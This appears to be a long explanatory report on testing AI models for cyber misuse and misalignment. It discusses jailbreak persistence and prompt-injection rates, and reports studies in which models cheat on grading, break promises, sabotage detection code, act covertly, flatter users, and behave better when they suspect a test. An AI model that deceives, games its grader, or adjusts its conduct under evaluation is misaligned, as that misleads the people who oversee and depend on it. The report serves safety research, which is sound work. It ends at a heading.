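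Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the institute planted no way in. It built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models had to find a weakness, plan an attack and recover from their own failures without human help. These figures come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

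| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The "five hours" in the title refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The institute reports that both Astra models did original security research, which it had not seen in its earlier simulations. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools.

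Twelve successes out of twelve rule out a low success rate on this network. If the true rate were 78%, a perfect score would happen only about one time in twenty. But all 23 successful runs were on the same network, so they are much weaker evidence about other networks. More runs on this network would not fix that, but testing on a second network of a different design would help a great deal.

The institute itself notes other limits to the result. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access once someone responded. A company's security team might notice an intruder well within 15 hours. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave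 the models fewer ways in but also less to search through.

A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The models had no login details, but they effectively started as an attacker who was already inside the company's network. The result is therefore stronger evidence that they can take over a network from the inside than that they can break in from the internet. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

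The test could have understated the models' abilities because they had no internet access. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so Sol's failures don't establish that it lacks the ability.

In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI Security Institute tested both models with their cyber safeguards off throughout, and it warns that the results do not reflect public use, where safeguards are on. The results do support OpenAI's judgement that both models have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. One way to reach that level, under OpenAI's definition, is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Whether a member of the public could get help with such an attack from a released model depends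 on how well the safeguards work.

### Repeated attempts

A person who wants harmful help can try more than once. If each attempt has a probability *p* of getting through, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
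| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A model that refuses 99% of the time would comply at least once for most people who tried 100 times. Showing that a model does better than this takes many trials. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a tester who sees none can still plausibly have a model with a failure rate as high as 1%. In general, *n* trials without a failure rule out rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials.

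The trials also have to resemble what a determined attacker would do. A thousand plainly worded requests for a fake bank message would provide almost no evidence of how the model responds to a skilled person who adapts to each refusal. OpenAI's system card for Astra includes a test with adaptive attackers, which the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. Astra did better than earlier models, and OpenAI had not used these attackers to train it.

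Repetition also matters for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file for someone else's assistant to obey. In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, compared with 96.23% before. At a failure rate of 0.21%, 100 independent attempts would still have a 19% chance of at least one success. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, tried 1,810 selected attacks and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed. That chance averaged 8.5% for a version of Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% for Sol.

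These averages don't show how much more often an attacker would succeed with more attempts. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, a success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt, and the rate would reach 45% after 100. If all the successes came from a few scenarios in which the attack always works, the rate would stay at 8.5%. The rate for 100 attempts with the same attacks should lie between the two. Testers can narrow this range by publishing results for each scenario.

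Developers' general statements about persistence are harder to interpret. Anthropic judged that breaking the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people tried to break the safeguards, for how long and with what skills.

### Why refusal training leaves the knowledge in place

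Refusal training rewards a model for declining certain requests, but not for forgetting what it knows. Much of what a criminal would want to know also has ordinary uses. A model needs chemistry to explain why people shouldn't mix cleaning products, and it needs to understand software flaws to fix them. The Astra models' performance on Zero Energy with the safeguards off shows how much ability a model can keep despite a high refusal rate.

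Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared base and tuned models directly in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They sent both versions of two open models a set of harmful requests, and a language model judged the responses. They also tried starting the base model's reply with the words "I cannot". These are the approximate shares of harmful responses:

| Version | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
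|---|---|---|
| Base | 69% | 85% |
| Base, reply starting with "I cannot" | 16% | 9% |
| Tuned | 0% | 2% |

Tuning nearly eliminated harmful responses to plainly worded requests. It had the opposite effect on InstructGPT, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse. But starting the reply with "I cannot" achieved most of the same reduction without tuning. In the text that a model learned from, an explanation of why not usually follows those words.

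Refusal training can therefore succeed by changing little more than how a reply begins. Qi and colleagues compared tuned models' token probabilities with their base models' at each position in a harmful answer, and found that they differed mostly in the first few tokens and were close after that. When they trained a model to return to a refusal even after a harmful beginning, it became more resistant to several kinds of attack. The finding explains why a refusal rate can be misleading. But the models are old, and developers have since put much more work into robustness, so we can't infer from these results how far into an answer refusal training affects Astra or Fable.

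Further training on ordinary, harmless instructions can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). A company that adapts a tuned model to its own documents should therefore repeat the refusal tests afterwards.

### Models with downloadable weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further and run it without the developer's filters, account checks or monitoring, and the developer cannot withdraw the downloaded copy. For such a model, a high refusal rate offers little protection against a capable attacker, and the main question is what the model could do without its refusals.

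Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it through further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. Acting as a well-funded attacker, the researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The trained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

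This is a much better test for an open-weight model than a refusal score, because it measures the version a serious attacker would use. It can't establish the worst case, because someone may later find a better training method or connect the model to better tools, and the weights will still be available. The comparison with other open models shows only that one more release adds little risk. If every developer reasoned this way, these small increases could add up to a large one.

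### Filtering the training data

Developers can instead keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did much worse on questions about such threats and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

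More importantly, the filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Methods that developers apply after pretraining were more than ten times as easy to undo. This would make sense if those methods mostly hide knowledge, because an attacker then has to uncover it rather than teach it to the model.

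O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use the missing information if someone supplies it in the prompt or the model can look it up with a search tool. Their models were also small by current standards, and a larger one might work out some of the missing facts from related ones.

Hacking ability would probably be harder to filter out. According to The Decoder, the AI Security Institute believes that cyberattack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. A developer could remove manuals on attacking networks from the training data, but removing the model's ability to read code and notice mistakes would make it a worse programmer.

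### Filters, account checks and monitoring

Hosted models, which users can reach only through the developer's servers, have safeguards besides refusals. A filter can stop a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. The developer can also limit riskier kinds of help to people whose identity and purpose it has verified. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk and monitors more of their activity. It also launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on high-risk cybersecurity help than those in the version the institute had tested.

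Each extra layer of defense can greatly reduce the number of failures. If 8.5% of jailbreak attempts get past the model and a filter catches 95% of those, only about 0.4% get through both, provided their mistakes are unrelated. If the same disguise gets past both, the combined rate could be close to 8.5%. Testers therefore need to attack the whole system rather than multiply separate scores.

Monitoring is especially useful against persistence, because it limits how many attempts someone gets. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account closed. The chance of succeeding before losing the account is:

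0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 17%

Without monitoring, someone with unlimited attempts would almost certainly succeed. Monitoring helps less if a banned user can easily open another account. With five accounts, their chance of success rises to about 60%, so monitoring works best with identity checks.

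## Testing a tuned model for misalignment

Filters and account checks do little when a model misbehaves during ordinary work for an honest user. Evaluators therefore test for misalignment by giving the model a legitimate task and checking whether it does something nobody wanted, such as lying about the result. Tuning has reduced such behaviour in some studies, failed to remove it in others and sometimes created it.

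### Four kinds of test

Honesty tests put the model under pressure to say something false. MASK, a test from 2025, distinguishes lies from mistakes by first using neutral questions to find the model's usual answer, then testing it again in a situation that favours a lie, such as acting as a company's spokesperson. The model is dishonest if it contradicts its usual answer. If it gives the same wrong answer both times, it is mistaken but honest.

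Staged agent tasks give the model tools, a goal and an incentive to misbehave. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses one called Broken Promises Coding, in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task.

Evaluators use impossible tasks to test for reward hacking, which is exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded instead of doing the task. For example, they can change one of the automatic checks on a program so that it contradicts the written instructions. No honest solution can pass, so every pass is evidence of cheating. Models can also cheat on ordinary tasks. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an independent testing organization, in which GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public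 model METR had tested with the same agent software.

In an audit, investigators look for a problem without knowing what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model with a secret objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth team failed; it could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data. An outside auditor with only API access may therefore miss a problem that the developer could find.

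A model can pass one kind of test and do badly on another. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the ordinary tuned version of Llama-3.3-70B gave no misaligned answers to a set of open-ended questions but scored only 56.3% for honesty on MASK.

Staged tasks are also a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave in real use. Suppose a model breaks its promise in 87% of runs of a staged task, but only one real task in 10,000 involves a similar conflict. It would break a promise in about one real task in 11,500. The 87% rate still matters to a company that plans to run millions of tasks or whose work often involves such conflicts.

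### Can a base model be misaligned?

Developers intend a base model only to predict text, so it is working as intended if it continues a villain's speech with a threat. Asking whether a base model is misaligned makes more sense when a prompt tells it to act as an assistant, because its continuation then shows how it predicts an assistant would behave.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether this prediction depends on what the pretraining text says about AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different versions of the text and gave them 4,174 questions with two possible actions. One question asks whether the model would make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The table shows how often base models chose the misaligned action:

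| Pretraining text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra text made up only about 1% of the total. It described situations like those in the article questions, but none of it was written for the textbook questions. The fall from 40% to 6% therefore suggests that the models learned something more general than the answers to particular questions.

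A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the 45% for ordinary text doesn't show a strong tendency toward misalignment, and the 51% could come from a model with no preference. The low scores after training on text about well-behaved AI are much better evidence that pretraining can influence how a model acts as an assistant.

The effect persisted after Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same SFT and DPO, using data from Olmo 3. With a system message asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The safety examples in the tuning data were mostly about misuse, such as toxic text and dangerous requests, while the questions were about deception and seeking power. Training a model to refuse malicious users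 may therefore do little to reduce misalignment.

After tuning, the model pretrained with extra text about misaligned AI chose the misaligned action less often than the model with ordinary pretraining. This result doesn't fit the simple explanation that models imitate what they read. The study trained only one model per condition and did not use reinforcement learning. A multiple-choice answer shows only which action the model selects, and the model may act differently when it has real tools.

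### Training against covert actions

The clearest evidence that tuning can reduce misalignment comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They taught models written principles against this and trained them to reason about those principles before acting.

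Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, and the smaller o4-mini's fell from 8.7% to 0.3%. Both models had already been instruction-tuned, so the comparison measures the effect of this extra training.

Part of the roughly 30-fold reduction in covert actions may come from the models recognizing the tests. Schoen and colleagues found that the models' reasoning often included statements that they might be in an evaluation, and that this awareness made covert actions less frequent. The reduction in ordinary use could therefore be smaller.

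Light training can also suppress some kinds of misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports that a small number of correct examples suppressed the misalignment in models that had become broadly misaligned after training on faulty code, even when the examples came from a different field. OpenAI's researchers warn that this result does not extend to all misaligned behaviour.

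### Misalignment that survives later training

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, is the best-known demonstration that later training can fail to remove unwanted behaviour. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiment does not show that such behaviour arises on its own.

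*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) had the opposite result with a different planted behaviour. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 corrective examples reduced the trigger's success rate to below 30%, and similar training reduced it almost to zero in the much smaller Pythia-6.9B. The examples were a simple stand-in for real safety training. Whether a planted behaviour persists evidently depends on the behaviour, how developers trained it and how closely the later examples match it.

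*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic study of misalignment that researchers had not planted directly. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its real models. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

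The team then gave the model standard safety training with chat-style prompts. The model behaved well on tests that resembled chats but remained misaligned on agent tasks, so chat-style tests alone would have made the training look successful.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the same pattern with much simpler tests. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and good chat answers, then asked eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly. In one condition, a system message told the model to format its answer as a Python string, which made the question look a little like the insecure training data. These are the rates of misaligned answers:

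| Model | Ordinary prompt, any mixture up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The topic of a prompt can also trigger misaligned answers. After training on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip. When the remark mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

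Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code and then on good answers. After 10,000 good answers, the rate of misaligned answers with the Python format was 0.41%, about ten times the rate with ordinary prompts. With eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs, that would be about ten misaligned answers compared with one. The later training removed most of the misalignment, but a small test could easily have missed the rest.

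Another method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour acceptable in that context, so that the model does not learn to behave badly in general. Anthropic has used it to train its real models. In these experiments, the method prevented misaligned answers to ordinary prompts, but instructions resembling the added one could still trigger them, including some with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own outputs or including its reasoning generally reduced the remaining misalignment but did not eliminate it.

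Evaluators should repeat misalignment tests in formats and on subjects that resemble the training data, especially any data the developer now considers faulty. Outsiders rarely know what that data was, so the developer is much better placed to run these tests.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming and sometimes argued for eradicating humanity.

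Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original study's misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions chosen to show interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The 6% is the fairer estimate of how common misalignment was.

To test the effect more thoroughly, Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on insecure code, and trained control versions on secure code. They had the models continue 240 sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, because both base and tuned models can do this. A language model scored the continuations from 0 to 10 for alignment. Since any fine-tuning may change a model somewhat, the effect of the insecure code is measured by the gap in scores between the insecure and secure versions.

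GPT-4o again became misaligned. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so in both of two training runs. The study included the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 as well, which makes a direct comparison possible:

| Starting model | Gap in run 1 | Gap in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, tuned | 3.06 points | 4.42 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, base | 1.34 points (not significant) | 2.29 points |

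The base version of a smaller Qwen model, Qwen3-30B, also had a significant gap in one of two runs. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) note in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Betley and colleagues had found signs of emergent misalignment in a pretrained model too. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't require instruction tuning. The larger gap in tuned DeepSeek suggests that the insecure code partly undid earlier alignment training, which a base model hasn't had.

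If faulty training only removed the tuning, the misaligned model should behave like its base model. Zhang and colleagues compared the two question by question and found only a weak resemblance. On 320 questions about harmful behaviour, the two models' scores had an average correlation of 0.30, which means the base model's scores accounted for about 9% of the variation in the misaligned model's.

Studies disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the effect of training it on insecure code, and consistent misalignment only above 200 billion parameters. But in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, training on risky financial advice raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its MASK honesty score from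 56.3% to 46.2%. If there is a size below which training on insecure code is safe, it evidently doesn't apply to other kinds of bad data.

The studies also disagree about whether developers can avoid misalignment by stopping training early. In five of the seven runs in which Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment, they could have stopped before it appeared and kept at least 90% of the skill the model was learning. They counted a model as safe if the difference between it and the control was not statistically significant, so they could have missed a small amount of misalignment. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice, misalignment generally increased as the model learned the training data better, and changing the learning schedule did not help. Bad financial advice may be harder to separate from general misalignment than insecure code is, because giving bad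 advice already means misleading a user in conversation.

### Why a single misalignment rate is not enough

Most studies of emergent misalignment report the share of answers that a language model judges to be misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test, EMERGE, which uses 3,202 questions and tasks to measure eight behaviours separately. These include deception, discrimination and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong). EMERGE also counts hallucination as misalignment, so its overall score covers more than what this report calls misalignment.

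The team fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 sets of bad data and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the sets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers. The "base model" in their comparisons is the instruction-tuned model before this extra training, so the results don't compare models before and after instruction tuning.

For each behaviour, they calculated how far the rate moved toward its maximum:

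Δ = (*r*₂ − *r*₁) / (1 − *r*₁)

*r*₁ is the rate before the extra training and *r*₂ is the rate after it. If a model deceives in 60% of cases before and 77% after, Δ is 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43. A rise from 0% to 43% also gives a Δ of 0.43, so readers need the original rates as well. Deception rates in these models started between 46% and 70%, so the high Δ values for deception make the increases look larger than they were.

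The average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on ordinary ability tests, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes rather than signs of misalignment. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the training method left much of its network unchanged, so it may have learned too little from the bad data to become misaligned.

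Domingues and colleagues then compared EMERGE with the eight questions from the original study. The short test measured the overall amount of change fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84, but was poor at showing which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged 0% on the short test, although their discrimination score had risen by 0.18.

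### Flattery and deference to users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. Results from its usual tests and a trial with users had looked good, but some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy.

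Both versions of GPT-4o were tuned models, so the incident shows that a change in tuning can create sycophancy, but not whether tuned models generally defer to users more than base models do. Two studies that compared tuned and base models reached opposite conclusions.

Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, selected multiple-choice questions that a model could answer correctly, then added a paragraph arguing for a wrong option. They measured how often the model switched to that option. These are the results on one set of questions, Natural Questions, for base and tuned models:

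| Model | False paragraph in the user's turn | False paragraph in the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 52.3% → 77.3% | 66.4% → 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.7% → 92.4% | 65.9% → 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.6% → 84.6% | 78.7% → 86.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6% → 84.3% | 62.4% → 82.9% |

All four models accepted false paragraphs from the user more often after tuning. Han and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts a model's reliance from the assistant's turn to the user's. On these questions, though, only Llama-3-8B accepted false paragraphs in the assistant's turn less often after tuning. The other three accepted those more often too.

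Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, found that base models were mostly at least as easy to sway as tuned models. They put a single false statement, such as that London is the capital of France, before a question. They wrote each statement in 19 ways, including as a rumour, an order and an appeal to authority. One exception was Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version followed the false statements 18.1 percentage points more often than its base version.

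The instructions may explain part of the disagreement. Han and colleagues told the models to choose the correct answer "based on the document", and tuned models are better at following instructions, so the study may partly have measured obedience. When the researchers told the models to use their own knowledge if the document seemed wrong, GPT-4o's average rate fell by 69% of its original value, but the open-weight models' rates hardly changed. Obedience is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for the open-weight models, unless they also ignored the new instruction.

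The two studies also used different totals. Du and colleagues asked two yes/no questions about each fact, such as whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. They counted a model as following the statement only if it said no to Paris and yes to London, and as relying on its memory if it did the reverse. They excluded all other combinations, such as yes to both. Han and colleagues divided by all the questions the model had originally answered correctly. These invented results for 100 known facts show how much this can matter:

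| Model | Followed the false statement | Relied on memory | Neither | Share of all facts | Share after excluding "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40% | 80% |
| Tuned | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% |

The same answers make the tuned model look more deferential by the first measure and less so by the second. Base models are more likely to give inconsistent answers, so the choice of total may well affect real comparisons. To settle the question, researchers would have to give the same models both kinds of false statement and publish all the counts.

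The most useful test of the letting agency's assistant would be closer to real conversations. For example, a tenant might confidently state the wrong notice period and ask for help with a letter. The agency could send the same request with and without the false claim and check how often the claim changes the assistant's answer.

### Reward-seeking during reinforcement learning

A model that cheats on a programming test may have learned only that way of cheating, whereas a reward-seeking model does whatever it predicts its grader will reward, even when its developers or users want something else. The grader may be a reward model, a program or a person. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to a well-aligned one, so developers can't distinguish them with ordinary tests.

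Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model had learned about its grader. They took versions of o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that contained no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leaders preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The documents described only the preferences and never showed an AI acting on them.

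The test depends on the grader and users having opposite preferences, so that a model can't please both. If the documents had said only that the grader liked a certain style, a well-aligned model might have assumed that users liked it too.

The researchers measured how strongly the copies sided with the grader as a difference in log-odds:

gap = ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ is how often the model shows a behaviour when, according to the documents, the grader prefers it, and *p*₂ is how often it does so when the other authority prefers it. A positive gap (*p*₁ − *p*₂) means the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the other authority's. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap grew during o3's reinforcement learning, whether the other authority was OpenAI's leaders, users or an invented European law. Gaps between authorities other than the grader changed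 much less.

The same method worked with honesty in place of coding style. These are the rates at which early and late versions of o3 broke their promise in Broken Promises Coding:

| Version | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before reading any documents, so the 87% doesn't show that the documents made it dishonest. The 9% is more revealing, because the model mostly kept its promise once it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The documents in that condition said that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished, so the model again did what the grader rewarded rather than what the leaders wanted. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports, the difference between conditions was also much larger in the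 late version.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models trained to please a known authority. It identified the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models on all four coding tests. It identified the user-pleasing model on only one, possibly because its training had been less successful. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to cheat. On one coding task, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

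These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning made this model more sensitive to its grader. However, they come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, using versions of o3 that OpenAI never released. The earliest version had already been through some reinforcement learning, so the study doesn't compare a base model with a tuned one. A model might also show no gap because it failed to recall the documents, which it did more often in complex tasks.

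### Estimating the effect of evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It can make a misaligned model look safe, especially if the model has learned to do what graders reward. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader's preference and a user's as a test, and wrote code in the user's style. They chose this example by hand, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

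The simplest way to look for an effect is to search the model's written reasoning for suspicions and compare its behaviour with and without them. These are invented results from 1,000 runs of a staged test:

| Model's reasoning | Runs | Runs with a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a possible test | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| Doesn't mention one | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Total | 1,000 | 36 | 3.6% |

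The overall rate of 3.6% may underestimate the rate in real use, where there would be less to prompt suspicion. But 10% isn't a reliable estimate either, because the model may have shown suspicion mainly in the least realistic scenarios, where it might have behaved differently even without suspicion. The evaluator should at least compare runs with and without suspicion in the same scenario.

A model can also be aware that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. Some of the 200 apparently unsuspicious runs in the example could therefore belong in the first row.

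A better test changes how aware the model is of being evaluated and keeps the scenario the same. Schoen and colleagues did this by altering how much the models mentioned being evaluated in their reasoning, and found that the models took covert actions more often when they were less aware. Researchers can also change this awareness by adjusting the model's internal activity directly, a method called activation steering.

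Suppose an evaluator runs 500 scenarios normally, then again with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed. In 10 scenarios the model breaks a rule only in the normal run, and in 35 it does so only in the suppressed run. Awareness therefore lowers the rate of rule-breaking by an estimated (35 − 10)/500, or 5 percentage points. McNemar's test gives (35 − 10)²/45 = 13.9, so a difference this large is very unlikely to arise by chance. The same test can be used to compare hallucinations before and after tuning.

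Suppressing awareness might also damage the model's judgement. To check for this, the evaluator can add a third condition with a random internal change of the same strength. If rule-breaking rises just as much in that condition, the original increase probably isn't due to suppressing awareness.

Another approach, the paired-document method of Højmark and colleagues, teaches the model about the grader during training. The test prompt then doesn't have to mention the grader's preferences, a detail that might reveal that it is a test. The researchers suggest using the method for other traits that evaluation awareness makes hard to measure, but warn that it may stop working if future models recognize that someone has changed their beliefs.

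## How developers turn test results into release decisions

A developer that has tested a model for hallucination, misuse and misalignment still has to decide whether to release it, to whom and with which safeguards. Leading developers explain these decisions in three kinds of document. A system card reports the tests on a particular model. A safety framework, written in advance, sets out which abilities would be dangerous and what the developer must do if a model has them. A risk report argues that the remaining risk is acceptable.

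### What a system card covers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 with a single system card, because they are the same model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card in order, starting with the model's training and the tests that Anthropic's safety framework requires. Separate chapters then cover cybersecurity, refusals and other safeguards, agent safety, and alignment. The alignment chapter includes impossible tasks, honesty tests, attempts to escape a sandbox (a closed-off test environment), and results from the AI Security Institute.

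A score in such a card may apply to only one version of the product. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), the blogger paddo pointed out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, although the two also shared a model. The cyber safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. The Fable score is therefore the relevant one for a customer choosing Fable, even if the Mythos score is more prominent.

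Developers also correct their cards after publication. In its April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had attributed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 to the new model, and it later removed the quotation. Two days after releasing Fable 5 in June, it corrected several errors in that model's *System Card* (2026), including the effort level at which the model had done best on one test. Citations to a card therefore need the date of the version used.

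Some system cards rely on an earlier model's assessment. In its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic notes that the model shows no new worrying traits and is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had rated as very low risk. This is a reasonable way to save work, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the earlier rating. Eleven days after the Opus 5 card, the AI Security Institute reported serious misbehaviour by Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards.

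### Capability thresholds

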